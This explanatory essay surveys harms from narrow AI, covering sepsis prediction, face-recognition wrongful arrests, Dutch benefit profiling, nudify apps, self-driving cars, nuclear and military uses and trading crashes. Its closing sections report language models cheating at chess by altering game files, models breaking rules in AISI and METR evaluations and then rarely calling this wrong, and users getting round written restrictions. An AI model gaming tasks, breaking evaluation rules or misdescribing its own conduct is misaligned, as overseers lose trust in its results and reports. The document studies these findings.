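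Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the model's alerts with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Scaled down to 1,000 stays, the results were:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| **No alert** | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| **Total** | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

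The model caught 22 of 66 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff had to examine about eight patients to find one case. Doctors had already found most of the cases it caught. Only about 5 of the 22 patients had not received antibiotics in time, so one alert in 38 was useful.

Epic had reported that its model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it 76–83% of the time. The outside study found 63%, and guessing would get 50%. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from the moment a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict the cases doctors had noticed, at the time they noticed them. Like the video-game boat that circled for points, it did better on its developer's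 measure than at its intended job.

The study does not show that the model killed anyone, and doctors could still diagnose sepsis without an alert. The more likely harm is that false alarms waste doctors' time and teach them to ignore later alerts. Results also varied between hospitals, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that the model's performance in outside tests ranged from worse than chance to strong. A hospital could find out how well the model would work there only by testing it on its own patients, and many hospitals adopt such tools without doing so.

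Epic released a second version in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. It beat the original at every site, scoring 82–92% on the same measure. But when it was set to catch 60% of cases, 74–87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. The score needed to catch that many cases ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100 across sites, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients or get far too many alerts. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old one.

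### Arrests after a face-recognition match

In June 2021 Kimberlee Williams, from Oklahoma, was making a delivery to a military base when a routine identity check turned up Maryland arrest warrants for bank fraud. She had never been to Maryland, but she spent six months in jail before the case collapsed.

Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance on facial recognition technology*, trace what went wrong. Both work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which has taken up Williams's case. A bank investigator had sent a security-camera picture to an email list of police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran it through face-recognition software and sent back Williams's name. The bank investigator told police in one county that the match came from software, but told police in two others only that someone had "recognized" the suspect. The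 detectives compared the photographs and thought they looked alike, but none of them checked whether Williams could have been in Maryland at the time.

Comparing the photographs was a poor check because the software searches a database for similar faces and can return a close match even if the culprit isn't there. An innocent person it picks out will tend to look like the culprit, so a detective who compares the two faces is mostly repeating the test that produced the mistake. Witnesses have the same problem, and at least seven wrongful arrests followed photo line-ups in which the software's choice appeared among people who looked less like the culprit.

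Other evidence would have been much more useful than the face recognition matches. New York police arrested a man who was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the suspect. Police in New Jersey arrested another man without waiting for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else. Police made mistakes like these long before they had face recognition, but without the software, detectives in Maryland would have had no reason to suspect a woman in Oklahoma.

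Sources give different counts of known wrongful arrests after false face recognition matches. Yu and Wessler's list for the ACLU had 14 cases in the United States by about April 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* put the number at nine or more in March. In June, Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* called Robert Dillon the fifteenth person, although he was already on the ACLU's list. That list does not include Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Kentucky arrested in 2024, so the total is at least 15 if his account is right.

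Most of the people in the known cases are Black, and several studies have found that the technology makes more false matches for people of colour. Biometric Update reports that the best algorithms now show very small differences between groups. Even an algorithm that was equally accurate for every group would still pick out innocent lookalikes.

Courts and police forces have begun to respond. In November 2026 a federal judge allowed Osorio to sue the detective, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective's department already had a policy of treating matches only as leads, which suggests a written policy isn't enough. Detroit police, who made three of the 14 arrests, went further in a 2024 legal settlement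 and can no longer request a warrant based only on a face-recognition lead and a photo line-up. The OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026) reports that the department's searches have fallen by 91% since 2023.

### A risk score for childcare benefits

The Dutch tax authority used a model to decide which childcare benefit claims to examine more closely. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) says the system scored each application by the risk that it was inaccurate. Civil servants then gave high-scoring applications extra checks. A Politico article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, says that the system started in 2013 and that its risk indicators included dual nationality and low income.

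The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later analysed every application from 2014 and 2018. On average, parents of foreign descent were up to twice as likely as parents of Dutch descent to face checks or enforcement, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022).

When officials check one group more often than another, the results can make the extra checks seem justified. Suppose 5% of applications from each of two groups contain mistakes, and officials check 10% of the first group's applications and 20% of the second's. For every 1,000 applications from each group, they will find 5 mistakes in the first and 10 in the second. Anyone who looks only at the mistakes found will think the second group makes twice as many. A model trained on those results will then direct officials to keep checking the second group more often.

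Amnesty International says that the tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud as a result of this system. That probably puts too much of the blame on the model, which only helped to choose whom to check. Families were ruined by what officials did next, which often included demanding years of benefits back because of a small error. The same biased score would have been an unfair nuisance if officials had only asked for a missing form, while punishments this harsh would have ruined many people even if officials had picked families at random. The model mainly directed a cruel policy at immigrants and the poor.

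The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The wider practice of data-driven fraud profiling continued, and in May 2026 NL Times reported that a commission had urged a halt to it because of the risk of discrimination.

### Apps that make fake nude images

"Nudify" apps turn an ordinary photograph of a real person into a fake nude image. Unlike a sepsis predictor, which does harm when it is wrong, these apps do harm when they work as intended, and more convincing images do more harm. Some adapt general image generators, so they are narrow only in the sense that the app has a single purpose.

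The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found 181 websites offering "nudify" tools, with a combined total of more than 40 million unique visitors a month. Some charge as little as $1 an image. Of the 163 sites that people in the UK could reach, only two checked that users were over 18. Users' motives included sexual gratification, but the institute thinks that control and power matter more, and some people post the images publicly to humiliate the victim.

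The audience seems to have grown. Murphy (2023), in *‘Nudify’ apps that use AI to undress women in photos are soaring in popularity*, reported 24 million visitors in September 2023, though that figure is from a different research company and probably covers a different set of sites. Neither figure measures the number of victims, which ISD did not try to estimate. But if only one visitor in 100 made an image of a new person each month, 40 million visitors would produce 400,000 victims monthly.

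Nudifier sites depend on large technology companies. Indicator examined 85 of them in *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* and found that Amazon and Cloudflare appeared to provide hosting or content delivery for 62, and that Google's sign-in service worked on 53. In *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*, Indicator also reported finding more than 25,000 advertisements for nudifiers on Meta's platforms in 2025.

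This dependence gives those companies some power to limit the harm. Apple removed 15 apps and Google seven after researchers reported them, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design*. ISD could still easily find nudify apps in both companies' stores in March 2026, but the same searches no longer found them in June. The websites are harder to stop, even though the EU has banned AI systems made for this purpose. Graphika's *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, which followed such services until March 2026, found them "tenacious and adaptive" in the face of regulation and moderation.

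### Self-driving cars compared with human drivers

Narrow systems can also prevent harm, and the best evidence comes from Waymo, which runs taxis with no human driver. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by company researchers, covers Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles. It compares the rates of 11 types of crash with the rates for human drivers in the same areas. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

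Waymo benefits from such results, so an independent study is more persuasive. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reports its study of about 50 million driverless miles in four cities from 2021 to 2024. The researchers counted only crashes serious enough that a person would normally report them to the police. Waymo's cars had 64, or about 1.3 per million miles. This was 68% below the human rate, which works out to about 4 per million miles. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% below that of human drivers.

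Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and in Austin it was 4% higher, though the Austin sample was small. The human average includes drunk and drowsy drivers, so Waymo's lead over a careful, sober driver is probably smaller.

Waymo's own figures, summarised in EVwire's *Waymo safety update*, cover more than 220 million miles up to March 2026. They show 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 45 crashes. Deaths alone are still hard to compare because they are rare. American drivers have a little over one fatality per 100 million miles, so only about three would be expected over that distance at the average rate.

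On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, a statement by the U.S. Attorney's Office, the Cruise car ran over the woman and stopped. Its detection system did not register that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over to the side of the road and dragged her more than 20 feet.

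Pulling over after a crash is usually sensible, but almost any human driver would have known that the woman was under the car and would have kept the car still. A month later, the company recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software.

Cruise's first written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Cruise (2024) later published a law firm's investigation, which found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company met with officials the day after the crash. Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine and a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA. California took away its licence to run driverless cars.

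Neither company's record represents the whole technology. Waymo's suggests that replacing human drivers with a good narrow system prevents many injuries, but it doesn't show how safe a worse system from another company would be. Cruise had 50 of the crashes the IIHS researchers counted and Waymo had 89, including those with a human supervising. The researchers had no mileage for Cruise, so these figures don't show which company's cars crashed more often per mile.

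### What a count of incidents can show

The missing mileage is an example of a more general problem. A rate of harm is a fraction:

$$\text{rate of harm} = \frac{\text{number of people harmed}}{\text{number of times people used the system}}$$

Incident databases include only some cases of harm and usually don't show how often the systems were used. Fifteen wrongful arrests would be a terrible record for 1,000 face-recognition searches but a much better one for 10 million. US police do not publish a national total of their searches, so the true rate of wrongful arrests per search is unknown.

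The count of cases is unreliable too. A defendant may never learn that software produced the first lead. In Williams's case, the police did not tell the court about the software when they applied for a warrant. The OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025) notes that nobody knows the full extent of such arrests, because disclosure rules are limited. Even where reporting is compulsory, a company can file a false report, as Cruise did.

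The number of entries in a database is an even worse guide to how much harm is done. The AI Incident Database records the wrongful arrests of at least eight people as one entry, *Incident 896*. The OECD's database has one entry for a group of eight arrests and another for Detroit's three, and the two entries appear to overlap. A rise in entries from one year to the next might reflect more harm, more use of AI or more journalists looking for stories.

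Researchers can still learn from crash reports without mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the share of crashes of each type for driverless cars and human drivers. This method can include every company that files reports because it doesn't require mileage, but it can't measure crash rates. Such comparisons can show engineers which situations to work on.

These gaps matter less to the question of whether narrow systems do harm at all. The cases are real, and the Dutch scandal and the nudify apps affected large numbers of people. But to decide whether a hospital or a police force should keep using a system, we need a rate of harm and something to compare it with, as in the studies of Waymo.

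### Whether everyday harms can add up to a catastrophe

None of these cases is close to a catastrophe on its own, because each system's setting limits what it can do. A sepsis model affects only hospital patients, and a benefits score affects only applicants. The harm also grows in proportion to use, whereas a virus can keep spreading without further action by the person who released it.

But a setting can be very large, and small harms accumulate until somebody notices them:

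$$\text{total harm} = \text{harm per day} \times \text{days before someone stops it}$$

People usually notice a dramatic accident quickly. California suspended Cruise's permit 22 days after one of its cars dragged the woman. But the Dutch system ran for years before the scandal broke, and more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using Epic's original sepsis model four years after the Michigan study.

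A rough calculation shows how an error could cause many deaths without being noticed. Suppose that 700 hospitals use the same model, that 100,000 of their patients in total die of sepsis each year, and that distracting alerts raise this number by 1%. The result would be 1,000 extra deaths a year, but only one or two at the average hospital, too few for its doctors to notice. These figures are invented, and a good model might prevent just as many deaths. Wong, Currey and colleagues did not set out to measure whether Epic's second version changes how many patients die.

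## Could narrow systems in war or finance contribute to a catastrophe?

Narrow systems in war or finance could contribute to a catastrophe even if their abilities are modest, because people connect them to weapons and markets that can do enormous damage. The harms in hospitals, police stations and benefits offices grew one case at a time, whereas a false report of a nuclear attack could prompt a retaliatory launch that kills millions of people in an afternoon.

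On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Its staff had updated the program that sent orders to stock exchanges but missed one of eight servers, where old code began sending orders without stopping. The program was much simpler than a chess engine. It could do so much damage because the firm let it trade billions of dollars' worth of shares without human approval.

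Speed made the loss worse. If the program had sent one order an hour, somebody would have noticed the mistake before it cost much.

A system can also contribute to a catastrophe without doing anything, if a rival believes that it works. Software that finds submarines has no authority to launch a missile, but it could frighten the country that owns the submarines.

### How better detection could weaken deterrence

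Nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation. If a country could still destroy its attacker's cities after a surprise attack, attacking it would be suicidal. Strategists call this ability a second-strike capability. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, explain how AI could weaken a state's confidence in it. Their argument, which draws on three RAND workshops held in 2017, goes roughly like this:

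1. Missiles became accurate enough to destroy silos, so the major powers put some of their weapons on submarines or mobile launchers.
2. Those weapons are safe because enemies don't know where they are.
3. Software that combines satellite pictures, radar and other data could narrow down their locations, so an attacker would need fewer warheads to destroy them.
4. The owner can't be sure how well the enemy's software works, or that the enemy would never use it.
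5. In a crisis, the owner might launch its weapons for fear of losing them, or it might prepare in advance to launch at the first warning.
6. The enemy can foresee this, which gives it a reason to strike first.

This can happen even if the software doesn't work, as long as the owner of the weapons thinks it might. Geist and Lohn suggest that a nearly effective system could be more dangerous than one that already works.

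Russia seems to have reacted this way. According to Geist and Lohn, fear for its mobile missiles apparently led it to reinvest in large silo-based ones, which it would have to launch while an attack was still under way. It also developed Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone meant to get past American defences. But Russia also worried about American missile defences, so AI was at most part of the reason.

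### Why a disarming strike would still be hard

Finding a mobile launcher is not enough, because it can drive away before a warhead arrives. If it moves at speed v and the warhead takes time t, the launcher could be anywhere in a circle of radius vt. If a warhead destroys launchers within a distance r, the attacker needs at least this many warheads for each launcher:

$$n = \left(\frac{vt}{r}\right)^2$$

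Suppose a launcher moves at 40 km an hour and a warhead destroys any launcher within 4 km. During a ten-minute missile flight, the launcher could reach anywhere in an area 2.8 times the size of the area one warhead destroys. The attacker therefore needs at least three warheads, and probably more because the areas they destroy overlap. With a two-minute flight, one is enough. In Geist and Lohn's more detailed model, the attacker needed three large warheads or five smaller ones for a ten-minute flight, but only one or two for cruise missiles fired from nearby. Better recognition software does not shorten the flight, so Geist and Lohn suggested agreements to keep such missiles away from a rival's launchers.

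The attacker also has to destroy almost every submarine and launcher at once. If a country has 60 of them in hiding, and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying them all is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. Even at 99% each, it is only 55%. These figures are invented and assume that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so a single surviving submarine could deny the attacker any real victory.

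Submarines are especially hard to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies rely mainly on sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Horowitz adds in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that underwater drones have little power and struggle to communicate. Even monitoring the narrow passages that British and Chinese submarines must use would require advances in batteries and electronics as well as AI. Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick's view that missile submarines will remain reliable for at least 20 years. *Transparent Oceans?* (2020) is more pessimistic, but its forecast is for the 2050s.

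*Hide and Seek*, an MIT thesis, estimates that tracking launchers on land by radar would take 50 or more satellites and a few hundred billion dollars, and that the defender could defeat the system with inexpensive countermeasures. The cost may be less of an obstacle now. Fetter and Sankaran (2024) calculate in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* that putting a kilogram into orbit cost about $65,000 on the Space Shuttle and costs about $1,500 on a recent SpaceX rocket. But more satellites won't help much if the software can't tell a launcher from a decoy.

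Fetter and Sankaran also describe an experimental US Air Force missile-recognition program that had trained on a single missile seen at an oblique angle. When testers showed it several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25% of the time but reported a success rate of 90%. An enemy would also try to fool the software, as researchers did with KataGo. In the 1991 Gulf War, the Patriot missile defence system needed eleven software changes because Iraqi missiles unexpectedly broke up in flight. Planners of a disarming nuclear strike could not count on having time to make such changes.

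This makes a successful disarming strike using narrow detection software unlikely any time soon. The danger of rivals believing such a strike is possible is harder to dismiss, although the Cold War gives some reassurance. Winter-Levy says the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines for part of the 1960s to 1980s, and this didn't lead to war. Horowitz expects countries that are confident in their second-strike capability to take fewer risks with AI, and countries that doubt it to take more. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* accepts that a disarming strike is nearly impossible now but argues that AI-assisted research could change this by the mid-2030s. That argument concerns AI that does research, not software that only detects submarines.

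### False alarms of a nuclear attack

In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system showed American missiles approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly reported a malfunction instead of an attack. The system did not use machine learning. A modern classifier might be far more accurate, but most of its alarms would still be false because nuclear attacks are so rare.

Suppose that a classifier checks for missiles once a minute, never misses an attack and gives a false alarm once in a million checks. A year has 525,600 minutes, so it would give about 0.53 false alarms a year. If a real attack comes once a century, or 0.01 times a year, the chance that an alarm is real is

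$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.53} \approx 0.02$$

About 98% of the alarms would be false, even though the classifier is right 99.9999% of the time. The result changes a great deal with the circumstances:

| Situation | Chance of an attack | False alarms per million checks | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary times | Once a century | 1 | 2% |
| Ordinary times, with a second sensor that wrongly confirms 1 false alarm in 1,000 | Once a century | 0.001 | 95% |
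| Crisis | 1% a day | 1 | 87% |
| Crisis that also causes more false alarms | 1% a day | 10 | 41% |

A second sensor helps enormously if its mistakes are independent of the first one's, but two classifiers trained on the same data might make the same mistake. Horowitz points out that developers would have to train such classifiers on simulated attacks, because there are hardly any real ones. Developers could count false alarms in peacetime, but they couldn't know how many to expect in a crisis, when rivals may be moving forces and jamming sensors, and when officers have most reason to believe an alarm.

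Horowitz worries that a military that trusted its software completely might remove the watch officers, or that an officer in Petrov's position might defer to the machine. But armed forces test their equipment and dislike giving up control of nuclear weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) reports that just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have explicitly said they intend to keep humans in control of decisions to use these weapons. Human control offers little protection, though, if the person has neither the time nor a reason to doubt the alarm.

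Good software could also make nuclear war less likely. Existing warning systems give false alarms too, and Geist and Lohn think AI might make them more reliable. Horowitz adds that faster detection could give leaders more time to think. They would get that time only if their militaries used the extra minutes to check the warning instead of launching sooner.

Software used only in conventional war can also raise nuclear risks. SIPRI notes that conventional and nuclear forces often share satellites, missiles and command systems. If a country used AI in a cyberattack on a satellite to win a conventional battle, the victim might think its nuclear forces were under attack.

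### Target lists in Gaza

In November 2023, the Israeli military's website described Habsora ("the Gospel"), software that automatically analyses intelligence and recommends targets to human analysts. In an interview before the 2023 war, Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the military, said that Israel used to find 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the system produced 100 a day in the 2021 conflict.

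The most serious allegations come from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, whose accounts the news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published in April 2024. The officers said a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said the army knew from a sample that about 10% of Lavender's identifications were wrong. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the person was male.

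The military denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently and check that an attack would be lawful.

In both accounts, software helped select targets and people approved them, but the accounts differ on how much the people did. If the officers' figures are right, one person could have approved all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, and about 3,700 of them were mistakes.

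The war has killed tens of thousands of people, so it meets the threshold of thousands of deaths for a catastrophe. Nobody has published a reliable count of how many died because of a software recommendation. Commanders also chose the bombs and decided how many civilian deaths to accept. But Kochavi's figures suggest that a shortage of targets had once limited how much Israel could bomb. If so, the software could have increased deaths even if its targets were as accurate as those analysts found by hand.

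### Drones that guide themselves in Ukraine

The best-documented software used in Ukraine steers an explosive drone only for the last part of its flight. A pilot flies the drone by watching video from its camera, but jamming often cuts the radio link shortly before impact. With terminal guidance, the pilot selects a target on the screen, and the software tracks its image and steers the drone the rest of the way.

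Both sides use such drones, and several companies openly sell the technology. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. Such figures may be too high, because the evidence for them comes largely from people who build or fly the drones.

It is less clear how often drones choose their own targets. Saker, a Ukrainian company, said in 2023 that its drones had carried out a few attacks without a human operator. Ukraine's military intelligence said in 2025 that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. Both claims come from interested parties. Ukrainian officials generally say that people decide what Ukrainian drones attack.

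A drone with terminal guidance steers itself at the end of its flight, but a pilot still has to choose each target, which limits how many attacks an army can make at once. Drones that found their own targets would remove this limit. A small team could then launch thousands of them, and a flaw in the software that recognises targets would affect every drone. The programs that learned dogfighting in simulators might remove the same limit for fighter jets.

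### The stock market crash of May 6, 2010

At 2:32 p.m. on May 6, 2010, an American mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Prices were already falling because of worries about Greek debt. That September, the two US market regulators published a joint account of the next few minutes.

The fund set its program to sell contracts at a target rate of 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose programs typically hold contracts only briefly, bought many of these contracts and soon began selling them to one another. This increased the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

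For example, if the market trades 20,000 contracts in a minute, the program tries to sell 1,800 in the next. If high-frequency traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 40,000, the program tries to sell 3,600, even though there are no new buyers. On the day, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but ended up with only about 200 more.

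Many other firms' programs stopped trading when prices moved too sharply, which was sensible for each firm but left even fewer buyers. Some shares briefly sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, at its lowest. The futures exchange then automatically paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Much of the fall reversed within half an hour.

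The futures exchange disputed that the fund's sale had caused the crash. Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, later pleaded guilty to manipulating the same market with orders he intended to cancel, though experts disagree about how much those orders contributed to the crash. The programs the regulators described mostly followed fixed rules, and they didn't need to be intelligent to make the crash worse.

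### Trading models that act alike

Trading programs can cause trouble by acting alike, even if they never trade with each other. Suppose that 100 funds each have a 5% chance of selling heavily on a given day. If they decide independently, about five will sell. If they all use the same model, there is a 5% chance that all 100 will sell at once. Something similar happened in August 2007, when several hedge funds with similar computer models sold the same shares and suffered large losses within days.

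Regulators now worry that AI will make this more common. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from major economies, warned in November 2024 that widespread use of the same models and data could make firms trade more similarly. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that a model might learn that it makes more money during market stress and then act to make stress more likely, though the committee had not observed this.

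Some experimental evidence supports the broader worry. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji put simple learning programs into a simulated market and found that the programs learned to collude without communicating. Each program was narrow and designed only to seek profit. Real markets have many more participants, which probably makes collusion harder.

A crash that reverses in half an hour is not a catastrophe, even if shares lose hundreds of billions of dollars in value. Lasting damage would require something more, such as the failure of large banks. Since 2010, US regulators have introduced limits that pause trading in a share when its price moves too fast. Such pauses work less well for currencies, which mostly trade outside any central exchange.

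### How experts rate these risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants see each other's anonymous answers and reasons after each round and can change their own. The experts rated 24 risks and estimated the chance that each would cause a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy.

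The category that covers weapons and cyberattacks had a 21% chance if governments and companies took no new measures against AI risks, and a 12% chance if they made practical, cost-effective efforts. When experts picked their three greatest concerns, they chose this category most often, with 26.8% naming it. They judged finance and national security to be among the most vulnerable sectors across most of the risks.

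These figures don't isolate narrow systems. The weapons category covers both governments' autonomous weapons and individuals' use of chatbots to write malware or design pathogens. The study also had no separate questions about trading programs or nuclear warning systems.

The percentages may also be too high. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. The financial threshold is much easier to reach than a million deaths. The study is better evidence that experts take weapons seriously compared with other AI risks than of how likely a catastrophe is.

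### Is the danger in the AI or in the weapon?

Most of these dangers would exist without AI. Nuclear weapons are older than machine learning, ordinary software produced Petrov's false alarm, and an army can kill thousands of people using a handwritten list of targets. One might conclude that the danger comes from the weapon or the institution and the AI hardly matters.

The risks can often be reduced without changing the AI itself. Participants in Geist and Lohn's workshops mostly doubted that arms control could apply to AI, but some pointed out that states could monitor and limit the sensors it depends on. Keeping missiles away from a rival's launchers would help no matter how good the detection software became. In 2010 the exchange stopped the fall in futures prices without changing any of the trading programs.

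AI can still add to the danger. A missile can't destroy a launcher that nobody can find, so software that finds launchers makes the missile more dangerous, though the software would be harmless if nobody could attack what it found. As with other dual-use tools, the AI should be judged by how much harm it adds. Without its targeting software, Israel's military might have had far fewer targets to bomb in Gaza. Removing AI from a warning centre might increase or reduce false alarms, depending on how good the software was and how much the officers trusted it.

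The five-second pause in 2010 also worked because trades are easy to stop and the exchange could cancel some of the worst ones afterwards. A land-based missile takes less than 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and nobody can call it back, so any safeguard against a false alarm has to work before the launch.

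## Is a single-purpose product built on a general model still narrow?

A single-purpose product built on a general model is narrow in how people use it, but usually not in what it could do. A shop's delivery bot, for example, keeps the other abilities of the language model behind it. Such products are common in 2026, partly because adapting a general model is convenient. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) notes that developers who want a model for one domain typically train a general model further instead of starting from scratch.

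### How developers hold a general model to one task

The easiest restriction to add is a written instruction, such as "answer only questions about deliveries", which the model receives with each customer's message. The instruction doesn't change the model's weights, so the model keeps all its abilities, and a customer may find wording that gets it to ignore the instruction. A filter is a separate program that blocks certain messages to or from the model, but it can miss a disguised request.

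Further training, or fine-tuning, changes the model's weights. The developer might train the model on thousands of polite refusals to discuss anything but deliveries. The resulting restriction may be shallow, however. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found safety training mainly affects the first few words of a model's answers.

In all these products, the other abilities are present but discouraged, whereas Stockfish never had any.

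### Language models that cheated at chess

In early 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI, told several language models to win a game against the chess engine Stockfish. Morris (2025) reports in *Sore loser* that the models played black and entered their moves through a shell, a program that runs typed commands on a computer. The shell also let them read and change the game's files. According to Popular Science's *AI tries to cheat at chess when it’s losing*, the researchers gave the models a scratchpad for writing out their reasoning and watched hundreds of games.

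None of the models was good enough to beat the chess engine Stockfish fairly. Some tried to win by altering the game's files or by using Stockfish to choose their own moves. Schneier (2025) quotes figures in *More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules* showing that OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of its trials and succeeded in 6%. DeepSeek R1 tried in 11% and never succeeded. The other models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not try unless the researchers gave them hints.

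One model reasoned that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". That reading was defensible, since the instruction was about winning. The boat that circled for points also followed its objective literally. But it could exploit only the scoring rules of its own game, whereas a language model with shell access could interfere with the computer running the game.

These models are long out of date, so their cheating rates are mainly of historical interest, though what made the cheating possible still matters. They were much worse at chess than Stockfish, but they could read code, write commands and recognise that changing a file would change the result. An interface that accepted only legal moves would have left them no way to use those abilities, and they would have lost.

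### What newer models do

Gerson and Aditya, two researchers in an AI safety training programme, rebuilt the experiment for GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro, using both chess and a large version of tic-tac-toe. They added an honest way to win. In tic-tac-toe, a win earned 10 points and a loss or draw earned −1, but the model could exchange points for hints that gave it the best move. An honest win with one hint would still earn 3 points if the hint took 7, but if it took 11, the win would earn −1, no better than losing.

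All three models bought fewer hints and cheated more as the price of hints rose. Gemini 3 Pro was the most inclined to cheat and GPT-5 the least. When no hints were available, each model cheated either almost always or almost never. The study ran only 20 games at each price, but it suggests that designers can reduce cheating by providing an affordable honest way to do the job.

Models also cheat outside games. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can find a hidden string of characters by hacking into simulated computers, within set rules. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model AISI had checked sometimes broke those rules. The Decoder, a technology news site, gives rates for five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, ranging from 7.8% of 475 runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. When asked afterwards,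 the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

The independent evaluator METR (2026) estimates how long a task, measured by the time it takes a human, a model can complete with a 50% success rate. METR had trouble measuring this for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had run on its standard test set-up. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

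Evidence is mixed on whether newer models cheat more. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) found that rates of cheating generally rose from one release to the next until GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and its rate of cheating, and suspects that training methods matter more. Both findings can be right, since newer models differ from older ones in training as well as capability.

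*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested coding models on unseen problems in an environment where the answer could not leak. Nearly every model searched for the answer anyway, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui thinks the models learned this habit during training, in environments where they could find the answer.

These tests show that telling a general model the rules is a weak way to make it follow them. They don't show how often an ordinary product misbehaves, because a product such as a delivery bot seldom gets an impossible task and may have no shell access.

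### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning a general model for one task can also change how it behaves on others. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026) describes an extreme case, first reported in February 2025. Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and no comment or warning.

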